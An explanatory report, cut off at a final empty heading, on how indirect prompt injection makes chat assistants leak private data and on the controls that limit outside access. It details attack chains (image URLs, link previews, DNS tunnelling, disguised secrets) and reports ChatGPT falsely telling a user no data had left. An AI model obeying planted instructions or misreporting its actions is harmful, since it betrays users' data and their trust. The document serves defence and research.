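# Data theft from chat assistants by prompt injection, and the lockdown modes that limit outside access

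## How can text that an assistant reads make it give away private data?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot is built around a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Current assistants also search the web, open files and read the user's mail, so they take in text that strangers wrote. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. If the assistant can also access private data and send information out, the attack may lead to *exfiltration*, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it.

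Companies have responded by training models to resist planted instructions and by checking the links that assistants open. More recently, they have also offered settings, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, that cut off contact with outside systems. Such settings are needed because of the way a language model receives its input.

### One stream of text

When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the model receives a single text containing the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the conversation so far, and the page. The application joins the outside text to the user's request, as Microsoft (2025) explains. Developers add special markers to show which words come from the system prompt, the user, or an outside source, and they train the model to obey the first two and treat the last only as information. But the markers are part of the same text, and whether they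 have any effect depends on the model.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database code into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database its command and its data separately, so that the data can never run as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named prompt injection after SQL injection and hoped for a similar fix. By April 2023 he had added a note that an equivalent for language models looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that there may never be a complete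 fix, because a language model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and does not handle commands and data differently, as a database engine does.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from a model's internal activity alone. They then relabelled real user messages as output from an outside source. If the markers governed how the model represents text, the classifier should have classified these messages as outside text. Across four models, it instead gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the words came from the user, and never more than 20 percent that they came from outside. So models represent who is speaking, but they infer it largely from how the text sounds, which an attacker can choose.

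This confusion also predicted whether the attack worked. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an assistant to send a file away, keeping the planted command fixed and varying the words around it. The attack worked 2 percent of the time in the group where the command registered most weakly as the user's, and 70 percent of the time in the group where it registered most strongly. They probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

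### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is *direct* when the attacker types it, for example to get a company's translation program to do something other than translate. It is *indirect* when the attacker plants the text in content that the model reads for somebody else. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening program to approve it, and never uses the program directly. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one page with planted text can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. Data theft from chat assistants mostly involves indirect injection, because the user is the victim.

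In *jailbreaking*, by contrast, a user attacks the model's own rules to get an answer it would normally refuse. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, an article on Microsoft's news site, however, uses "jailbreak" for any direct prompt attack, and many writers use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Willison has long objected to this, arguing that developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking conclude that it only embarrasses the vendor and isn't their problem.

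Brodt and colleagues distinguish injection, which gets the attacker's words in front of the model, from jailbreaking, which overcomes a refusal. An attacker often doesn't need to jailbreak the assistant, because looking something up and sending an email are ordinary tasks for it. This matters for defence because a model that refused every request for dangerous information could still forward a user's emails to a stranger.

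### An invented example

A language model by itself produces only text. It acts through *tools*, which are functions the assistant can call, such as web search, code execution or sending an email. The model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. An *app* (or connector) links the assistant to an outside service such as a mailbox or file store. Its read actions fetch data, and its write actions send or change something. *Egress* is network traffic that leaves the system in which the assistant runs.

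Suppose Maria gives an assistant permission to read and send email from her account, then asks it to summarize the day's email.

1. The assistant calls the mail app's read action and gets nine messages. Eight are from colleagues and shops. The ninth, from a stranger, looks like a query about an invoice, but one paragraph addresses any assistant that happens to be processing the mailbox. It asks for the date of Maria's next dental appointment, to be sent to the stranger by return. This message is the *source*.
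2. The model takes the paragraph for part of its task. It searches the mailbox, finds a confirmation from the dentist and reads the date, which is the *private data*.
3. The assistant calls the send action and mails the date to the stranger. The send action is the *sink*.
4. Maria receives a perfectly good summary of nine emails.

The terms come from source-sink analysis, an established security engineering method that OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies to ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the assistant, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous once the assistant is influenced. An attacker needs both. Maria had allowed every call in her case, and all the software worked as its makers intended, but a stranger used text that the assistant read to control how it combined those calls.

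### The lethal trifecta

An assistant is open to this kind of theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its best-known name. All three are necessary, so removing any one prevents the theft. If Maria's assistant reads only messages from people she trusts, and their accounts are secure, the stranger's paragraph never reaches the model. If it can see today's nine messages but cannot search the rest of the mailbox, it has no appointment to report, though the other eight messages are still exposed. If it cannot send anything, it may still search for the date and even include it in the summary, but it cannot pass the date to the stranger.

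The argument follows from logic, so it doesn't depend on how easily injected text can mislead a particular model. It covers only theft. An assistant that can't send data out can still give a false summary because of something it read, or delete a message if it has a tool for that. Preventing theft also requires removing one of the three parts completely, which is harder than it sounds because a single connection can supply all three. A mailbox, for example, holds private letters, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and sends mail. The ability to send data out is an especially broad category. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

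Even so, the outward route is usually the easiest part to give up. People connect a mailbox so that the assistant can use their private data, and a summary of the day's email is of little use if it leaves out everyone the user does not already trust. But Maria's request did not require the assistant to send anything out. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, a comment on the release of Lockdown Mode, calls the outward route by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. Vendors seem to agree. In his 2025 article, Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks. He reported that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route out while leaving the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before. An assistant whose job is to answer letters or book tables loses more usefulness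 under such a restriction, because it must send information out to do that job.

The restrictions can also depend on what the assistant is reading at the time. David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Under this rule, Maria's assistant could no longer send messages or search her older mail once it opened the stranger's message, because she would never have let a stranger do either. It could still do both in a conversation that contained only her own words.

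### Model-based defences and deterministic controls

Some defences depend on a model's judgement. Developers write warnings into the system prompt, train the model to ignore commands in fetched text, or mark that text so it stands out, as Microsoft does with Spotlighting. They may also use a second model to check incoming text for attacks. Microsoft calls all of these defences probabilistic, meaning that they make attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some.

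The risk depends on how many times an attacker can try. Willison remarks that sellers of protective filters often advertise that they catch 95 percent of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64 percent after 20 attempts and 92 percent after 50. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker will do worse than the formula predicts by repeating the same wording and better by learning from each failure. Adding a second model to check for attacks doesn't solve the problem, since it reads the same hostile text and may be fooled too. OpenAI adds that the more developed attacks now contain nothing that looks like an attack, so detecting them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

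A *deterministic control* is a rule that ordinary software enforces in the same way whatever the model has read. If Maria's mail app has no send action, no text in a message can make the assistant send mail through it. OpenAI compares this to a customer service desk where the company expects callers to fool its staff sometimes, so its payment system caps the refund that any one employee can give. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist because they give hard guarantees, but it notes that nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically. The guarantee therefore covers only particular actions and routes, and data can still leave by a route that the rule's author overlooked.

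Asking the user to confirm falls somewhere in between. Software can ensure that Maria sees every email before it is sent. That would probably have protected her here, since she would easily notice a message to a stranger about her teeth. But she might look less closely after the fortieth request in a week. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, recommended confirmation as a simple safeguard but warned that attackers can trick people into approving or clicking the wrong thing.

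OpenAI says that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knows of fail because the model is trained to refuse them. Deterministic controls are meant to stop the attacks that get past the model, which may well include attacks the company does not know about.

### From a curiosity to a standing risk

The first public demonstrations were little more than pranks. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that a sentence submitted for translation could make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, print something silly instead of translating. Days later, people made a recruitment company's Twitter bot post absurd messages. The bot had access to nothing private except its own instructions, and it could only reply.

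In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone outside the conversation. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, look up personal data and send messages. In March 2023 the developer Justin Alvey showed a prototype of such an assistant, which searched his mail and sent replies at his spoken request. Willison used it to explain how tools turn prompt injection from a curiosity into "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

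Mail, files and web access have since become ordinary features of commercial assistants. Many also keep a memory between conversations, which lets planted text outlast the conversation in which it arrived. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that attacks had grown over three years from three distinct stages to as many as five. They argue that these attacks now resemble malware. Early planted text gave the model blunt orders, but the most effective examples that OpenAI now sees read like messages from con artists. In December 2025, OpenAI described prompt injection as a long-term problem, comparable to online scams. Researchers were still demonstrating thefts in August 2026, when SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported one against the Grok assistant that exposed users' chats and another against Microsoft 365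 Copilot that revealed a password.

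## By what routes does data leave a conversation?

Maria's assistant leaked her appointment through a tool designed to send things. Most of the leaks that researchers have found in commercial assistants instead used features that seem only to fetch something, such as an image, a web page or a link preview. These features can leak data because every request also sends information to the server. When software loads an image, it sends the server the image's full address, and the part after the server's name can contain almost any text. If the attacker runs the server and the assistant has written private data into the address, the data arrives with the request and stays in the server's log, even if the server never sends an image back.

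The routes differ in which component makes the outgoing request, and this determines which safeguards apply and who could notice it. The request may come from the user's browser, a messaging service, the provider's servers, or the sandbox (an isolated environment) where the assistant runs code. An assistant with write actions can also leave data in a message or document, from which another program later sends it on. Researchers have demonstrated all of these routes in working products. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, and none of their reports describes a theft from a real customer.

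### Images in the chat window

A model's answer appears on the user's screen as formatted text, which can include images. The model supplies only the image's address, and the user's browser fetches the picture as soon as the answer appears. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison calls these image requests a common way to steal data from chatbots.

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Aim Labs, a team at the security company Aim Security, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) gave the team's account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*.

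An attacker with no account at the target company and no inside help sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, perhaps for a summary of recent messages. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them, including the attacker's text, to the model's input. The model answers the question and, as the attacker instructed, includes an image whose address contains the most sensitive details it has found. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends those details in the request.

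Microsoft had three safeguards, and each failed for a different reason. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but it missed this email, which read like a work request from one person to another. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it only detected links in their usual notation, and the formatting language has a second notation with the same effect. The third safeguard, a *content security policy*, limited which domains the browser could load images from.

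The policy was a deterministic control, and it stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly. But the list of permitted domains included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web page previews, and this service would fetch any address it received. So the browser requested the image through Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server. The software enforced the rule correctly, but whoever wrote the list had overlooked what the Teams service could do. Willison records the same kind of oversight at the email company Superhuman.

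The employee would have seen an answer to the question and, at most, what looked like a broken image. The planted text also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer showed no sign of an outside message. Reddy and Gujral describe a weaker version that used a link instead of an image and would have needed a click.

Microsoft began partial repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot has since begun stripping embedded images and links in the second notation from outside content before the model reads it. They also mention reports of new options that restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in certain contexts, which may cause it to miss some relevant information.

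EchoLeak could have let a stranger steal a company's data with one email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, though they also say nobody is known to have used it outside the researchers' tests.

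The same kind of leak has happened twice more since then, both times through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Copilot's search function for businesses. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the victim had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The attack could reach emails, calendar entries and files.

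The researchers who discovered EchoLeak then found a version that needed no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced it on 3 December 2026 as one of three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how it worked. Copilot put confidential information into an image address, the browser requested the image through Bing, and Bing fetched it from the attacker's server. Microsoft closed this path on 15 November 2026, eighteen months after it fixed EchoLeak. In both attacks, the browser contacted only a service that Microsoft trusted, and that service contacted the attacker.

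Vendors don't always consider such a leak a fault. Willison notes that a researcher reported a data leak through images in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in November 2025, and Google classed it as intended behaviour. But Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue that Google was working to fix.

### Link previews in messaging apps

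Even if an assistant never displays images, the app that shows its answers can leak data. Many people now talk to agents such as OpenClaw through Telegram or Slack. When a message contains a link, these apps usually request the linked page to build a preview with its title, a description and a picture.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that link previews can leak data without a click. An older attack gets the model to give the user a link with private data in its address, but it succeeds only if the user clicks. A preview makes the same network request as soon as the agent's message arrives. Avoiding strange links therefore doesn't protect the user, because the data has already been sent by the time they notice the link.

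The messaging service's own software makes the request for a link preview. Slack and Telegram, for example, each use an automatic program to collect material for previews. Safeguards in the assistant's own chat window, such as a policy on where images may come from, therefore cannot block the request. Messaging companies designed previews for links that people chose to share, and had little reason to expect that an outsider could control what a chat participant posts. The Teams service in EchoLeak had the same weakness because it was also built to fetch previews.

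PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, found that OpenClaw was exposed in its default configuration for Telegram. It reports that turning off link previews, which takes one setting, stops the leak. The company also set up a public page where people can test other combinations of agent and app. The page records when a preview program visits, and testers are asked to say which agent was responsible. These reports identify combinations that leak, but they can't show how common such combinations are, because testers choose what to test and report.

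No single vendor can close this route. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to let developers control previews, ideally for each chat or channel, and wants agent makers to use that control or offer it to users. Until they do, protection depends on someone knowing about the setting.

### Requests from the provider's own servers

In the image and preview cases, the data left through a program that displayed the assistant's answer. An assistant that browses the web can make the request itself. ChatGPT's deep research mode, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail, so it can read private mail and open web pages in the same task. That gives it all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

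*ShadowLeak*, from the security company Radware, describes an attack that exploited this. The researchers assumed a mailbox containing a genuine personnel message, with an employee's name and home address, and an attacker's email, with instructions that the layout could hide from a human reader. The user then asked for deep research on the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read both messages and opened a page on the attacker's server, putting the employee's details in the web address.

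The researchers needed several attempts to get this far because OpenAI had trained the model to resist. The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside site, and it also refused when the email claimed the user had requested the transfer. When it did consider the link, it judged the link suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it. Later versions of the email sometimes got the agent to open the page, but often without the data, because it would not put readable personal details into a web address.

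The version that worked told the model to disguise the details first, on the pretext of protecting them in transit. Whatever checked the outgoing request then received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports a 100 percent success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. It also found that the earlier refusals varied from run to run, which favours an attacker who can try again. The model also revealed some of its reasoning, which helped the researchers see where each attempt had failed.

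A rule limiting where requests could go might have stopped this one, whatever it contained. According to Radware, OpenAI already had such a rule for images in the chat window, which could come only from a limited set of known domains. The researchers found no comparable limit on the pages the deep research agent could open, so they could send the data to any server.

The request came from OpenAI's cloud, not the victim's devices, so a company would not see the leak even if it inspected its web traffic, monitored its laptops and restricted its browsers. The user sees no image or link either. Radware called it the first purely server-side leak of sensitive data and "the quintessential zero-click attack". The user still has to start a deep research task that covers the hostile email, but this is ordinary use of the product.

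The lack of known victims is weak evidence that nobody used the method, because customers had no way to see such a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the disclosure was not evidence of a campaign against real users. If anyone did use the method, traces would most likely be in OpenAI's records.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged the fix on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports that OpenAI stopped the attack after hearing from Radware, but neither account explains what OpenAI changed. Radware later got past OpenAI's restrictions on links with an attack it called ZombieAgent.

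Radware demonstrated the method only with Gmail, but argues that it would work through any app that supplies text to the agent, including shared files, calendar invitations and Teams messages. It suggests removing hidden text from emails before the agent reads them, but considers this much less effective once an attacker has tricked the agent into misusing its own access. Radware, which is preparing to sell a product to protect agents, prefers software that continuously compares the agent's actions with the user's goals. Such a comparison would again be probabilistic, because it depends on judging what the agent is doing.

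### Code execution

ChatGPT can also write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI said the sandbox could not make direct network requests. Check Point, another security company, tried and failed to reach an outside site from the sandbox, but found that it could still look up domain names.

To contact a server by name, a program must first look up its numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). If the address isn't already stored, servers pass the query along until it reaches the one responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner can run. Because a name can have extra parts in front of the domain, a query can carry a message in the name itself. The domain's owner then receives the message without any web connection. Security specialists call this *DNS tunnelling* and knew of it long before chat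 assistants existed.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) describes how these lookups were used to get data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's safeguards covered the intended routes. Web search would not include sensitive chat content in a query. Customised versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, could send data to outside services only after the user had seen the data and its destination and approved the transfer. Name lookups triggered neither safeguard. Check Point adds that the model operated as if the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as transfers to refuse or mention.

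In one version of the attack, the victim pasted in a prompt from a website that promised better results or free premium features. After that, each new message in the conversation could leak, and so could the contents of uploaded files. In another version, an attacker built the instructions into a GPT, and the victim only had to use it. GPT builders are not supposed to see their users' conversations, but this version would have let a dishonest builder obtain data from them. Check Point did not demonstrate the attack with instructions that the model read on a web page or in an email, but the gap in the sandbox did not depend on how the instructions reached the model.

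For its main demonstration, Check Point Research built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for an interpretation. The GPT gave one, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. An attacker may well prefer these to the original file, since the model has already extracted the important information.

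The user saw no warning or request for approval. When asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently said that it had not and that the file was only in secure internal storage. This fits the model's mistaken assumption about the sandbox. Users therefore can't rely on the assistant to tell them whether data has leaked, because its answer may describe how the system should work rather than what it did.

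Check Point could use the connection to send commands into the sandbox and receive the results. Neither the commands nor the results appeared in the conversation or passed through the model's safety checks. Once the connection was open, the attacker no longer needed to persuade the model of anything. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

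Other sandboxes have had gaps too. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's mail, files and Teams messages, runs programs in a sandbox that blocks network access, but a service outside the sandbox copies files in and out. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* shows that a program in the sandbox could give this service any web address and the service would contact it. As in EchoLeak, a trusted service made a request for a component that was blocked from making it directly.

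The researchers put their program in a *skill*, a package of instructions and scripts that the agent uses for a certain kind of task. Users often download skills from the internet. The malicious skill produced the document comparison the user had asked for, and in the background it let the attacker read mail, files and earlier chats. Pressing the stop button did not help, because programs in the sandbox kept running after the agent's turn ended. This demonstration is closer to ordinary malware than to Maria's case, because the user had installed a hostile program, though PromptArmor says that injected text could exploit the gap too. PromptArmor reported the gap on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had addressed the problem.

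In one of the ReLeak attacks, data also left through code execution. According to Faisal, the researchers bypassed the network restrictions on the sandbox where Microsoft 365 Copilot runs Python, and sent data from it directly to an outside server. The instructions came from an email the victim had never opened. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and fixed it on 17 September 2026, about two months before it closed the image path.

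### Write actions in connected apps

Write actions are the most obvious way for data to leave, and vendors often guard them by asking the user first. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a message in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) found that Cowork sent messages to the user's own account without asking, and that the user had no setting to change this.

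A message to oneself can leak data even though nobody else receives it. Outlook and Teams load images from outside sites when the user opens a message, so an image address can carry the message's contents to one of those sites, as happened in EchoLeak. The approval rule checked only the recipient, not what would happen when someone opened the message.

PromptArmor demonstrated the attack with a skill that the user had found online. Five of the skill's 81 lines contained the planted instructions. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, Cowork used the skill and collected links that let anyone who has them download the user's recent files without signing in. It then sent the user a Teams message with these links hidden in image addresses. When the user opened the message, the links went to the attacker, who could download the documents, including financial records and personal data.

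The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. That is a small sample, but PromptArmor also reports that the wording of the user's request made no difference as long as Cowork used the skill. Cowork's automatic setting switched between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. When the researchers selected Opus 4.7 for the whole task, it searched more thoroughly for recent documents and leaked more of them.

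The user could expand a log of Cowork's actions and see that it had posted to Teams, but the log did not show the message's harmful content. PromptArmor adds that many people would schedule a weekly recap to run automatically. In that case nobody would be watching, and the leak could recur every week.

PromptArmor presented this as a risk in the product's design rather than a single bug, and reported no fix from Microsoft. As a workaround, it suggests that administrators block downloads of files with chosen labels or from chosen sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's file store for companies. Cowork then can't obtain the download links. This greatly inconveniences employees, who can view the affected files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. The workaround also seems incomplete. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) notes that the agent can still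 read files under this policy, so it could presumably copy text from them into a message.

A document, like a message, can carry data out of a conversation. In the remaining ReLeak attack, which Faisal describes, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contained a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's background software later processed the file and followed the link. The victim did not have to open the file or know it existed. Microsoft fixed this flaw on 11 November 2026.

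Some write actions can expose data without any request to an attacker's server. Copilot Cowork can reorganise shared folders, and PromptArmor warns that it may move a sensitive file to a place that more people can read. An attacker with access to that place, such as a guest of the company, could then open the file. Cowork can also edit calendar invitations, which other people receive, and display interactive cards that prompt the user to enter text or press a button. PromptArmor recommends that companies forbid employees to choose "Don't ask again" when Cowork requests approval for a write action. This would not have helped with messages to the user's own inbox, which Cowork sent without requesting approval.

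### The routes compared

The routes often overlap. EchoLeak combined an image with a preview service, and the Cowork attack used a write action to deliver an image. The table therefore sorts the cases by the feature the attacker misused and names the component that finally sent the data out. "No click" means the victim only had to use the product normally.

| Route and main case | What sends the data | What the user can see | Click needed? | Fix |
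|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the chat window: EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | The user's browser, through a Microsoft Teams service | A normal answer, perhaps with a broken image | No | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025; similar leaks through Bing followed in 2026 |
| Link preview: OpenClaw in Telegram | The messaging service's preview program | A message with a link, after the data has gone | No, if previews are on | The user or developer turns previews off |
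| Request from the provider's servers: ShadowLeak, ChatGPT deep research | The agent's browsing tool in OpenAI's cloud | Nothing; the employer's network monitoring shows nothing either | No | OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025, without public details |
| Code execution: name lookups in ChatGPT's sandbox | The sandbox, through the domain name system | Nothing; ChatGPT denied that data had left | No, once the user has pasted the prompt or opened the GPT | OpenAI completed its fix on 20 February 2026 |
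| Write action: Copilot Cowork's messages to the user | Teams or Outlook, when it loads the images in the message | A message from Cowork; the action log omits the harmful content | No, but the user must open the message | PromptArmor reported none; administrators can block file downloads |

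## How often do these attacks succeed?

The product cases show that assistants can leak private data, but not how often an attack would work, since a demonstration needs to work only once. Researchers measure that with an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates for prompt injection range from zero to 100 percent, but both the models and the tests differ. Some tests allow one attempt and others allow 200. Some use a fixed list of planted texts, while others let the attacker rewrite them. Some testers count every planted instruction that the model follows, while others count only data that leaves the system.

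### A small model with little protection

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured leaks from an assistant they built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They put an invented secret directly into the model's input and always asked the assistant to summarize a web page. The assistant automatically fetched the page, which had the attacker's text in its title, description, body or links. The researchers used their own server as the attacker's and recorded every request that reached it.

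The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88 percent (the paper's abstract gives about 89 percent). It never did in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the planted text must have caused the contact. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the answer on the user's screen looked harmless, so a safety check that reads only the answer would have missed almost all of them.

The model sometimes contacted the server without sending the secret. In half the runs, the planted instructions were to send the secret in one piece, and the first request contained sensitive data 97 percent of the time. In the other half, the instructions were to spread the secret over several requests so that each would look less suspicious. The small model often failed at this harder task, and the first request contained part of the secret in only 26 percent of those runs.

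Lan and colleagues then compared defences, with 30 runs for each, against a simple attack that always succeeded without a defence. A warning in the system prompt lowered the success rate to 67 percent. Markers around the outside text made no difference alone, but adding them to the warning lowered the rate to 57 percent. An *allowlist*, a list of the only destinations the assistant may contact, lowered the rate to zero, as did a rule against suspicious-looking addresses. With the allowlist on, the model still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but ordinary software stopped it each time.

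Two filters that inspected the content of outgoing requests also let nothing through, but these results are hard to interpret because the model attempted transfers less often with the filters in place. It attempted a transfer in every run with no defence, in 23 percent of runs with one filter, and in none with the other. A filter that acts after the model has made its request should not affect how often the model tries.

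Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker, with the secret in plain view and a minimal system prompt. Their 88 percent success rate is therefore a poor estimate for commercial assistants. The attack also tried to send the secret to a domain that no sensible allowlist would include, whereas EchoLeak sent data out through a permitted service. Still, all the defences faced the same attack, and only those outside the model stopped it every time.

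### What a fixed list of attacks can show

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave six models a decoy secret and tools that only recorded what the model tried to send. Each trial had two runs, one with a clean web page and one with a poisoned page. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the poisoned one, which excludes leaks that would have happened without the attack.

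The researchers first tested ten kinds of openly worded attack, with 20 trials of each kind on each main model. The attacks succeeded in 19.5 percent of trials against Llama 3.1 8B, 10 percent against GPT-4o mini and none against GPT-4o. Llama leaked data in 70 percent of trials when the page simply ordered it to, and in 45 and 75 percent for two other kinds, but almost never for the remaining seven. GPT-4o mini leaked data in every trial of one kind and in none of the others. The more capable models had lower overall rates because they ignored more kinds of attack completely.

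GPT-4o still ignored all ten kinds of attack when Rahman and Kim removed the instruction to keep the secret confidential, so its resistance did not depend on that instruction. They then reworded the planted text so that sending the secret looked like a routine part of the user's task. Across eight versions, including the unchanged original, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40 percent of trials, and two versions worked every time. Four of the other five models also leaked far more often. The exception was Mistral 7B, which had leaked in 26 percent of the original trials and whose rate barely changed. These results fit the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

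A zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks shows only that those wordings failed. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one attack wording that had always worked, and GPT-4o's leak rate for them ranged from zero to 100 percent and averaged 52 percent. An attacker can try several wordings and keep the one that works. If the attacker picks at random from the five, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52 percent with one wording, 82 percent with two and 96 percent with three.

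Inventing a new pretext was much harder. The researchers wrote 13 from scratch, and none succeeded in 130 trials. But some of the same ideas worked up to 60 percent of the time when the researchers inserted them into a page that had already proved effective. Most of the work is therefore in finding the first text that succeeds, and anyone who obtains a copy can easily adapt it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and success rates will differ for newer models, but a rate of zero in tests with fixed wordings would still not rule out that another wording works.

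### Why filters miss the better attacks

Rahman and Kim tested filters that examine text before the assistant reads it and filters that examine data before it leaves. For incoming text, they used GPT-4o mini as a guard, solely to spot instructions to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged the poisoned page in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean pages. The same model had leaked the secret in 62.5 percent of trials while writing a summary, so a model can detect an attack that it would otherwise follow. The researchers treat the guard's perfect score as an upper limit because they had told it exactly what to look for.

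The researchers' outgoing filter searched each request for the secret. When the planted text asked GPT-4o to disguise the secret first, the model leaked it in 50 percent of trials with the filter and 57 percent without it. An improved filter reversed the disguises the researchers had anticipated and stopped every leak that used them. The researchers then tested it on three disguises they had held back. One got through every time, and the other two never produced a leak, even without a filter. An allowlist would stop all of these leaks because it checks only where the data is going.

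Special training did not reliably prevent leaks either. SecAlign, a published version of Llama trained to ignore planted commands, blocked a standard attack in all 20 trials but leaked data in 32.5 percent of trials with reworded attacks. The untrained model leaked in 21.2 percent. Rahman and Kim don't conclude that the training made leaks more likely, because their results on identical tests had differed by about 13 percentage points between runs.

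OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks now use social engineering, the kind of manipulation con artists use. Its example is an email that outside security researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and lists some ordinary tasks, along with a claim that the recipient's assistant is authorized to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50 percent of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. OpenAI does not give the number of tests. The scenario closely matches ShadowLeak, an attack whose final version had a 100 percent success rate, according to Radware.

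An input filter could not recognise such an email as an attack without information on whether the meeting took place, whether the company has such a compliance system, and who owns the address. OpenAI says "AI firewalls", which sort incoming text into attacks and ordinary content, usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind.

### Tests on ChatGPT itself

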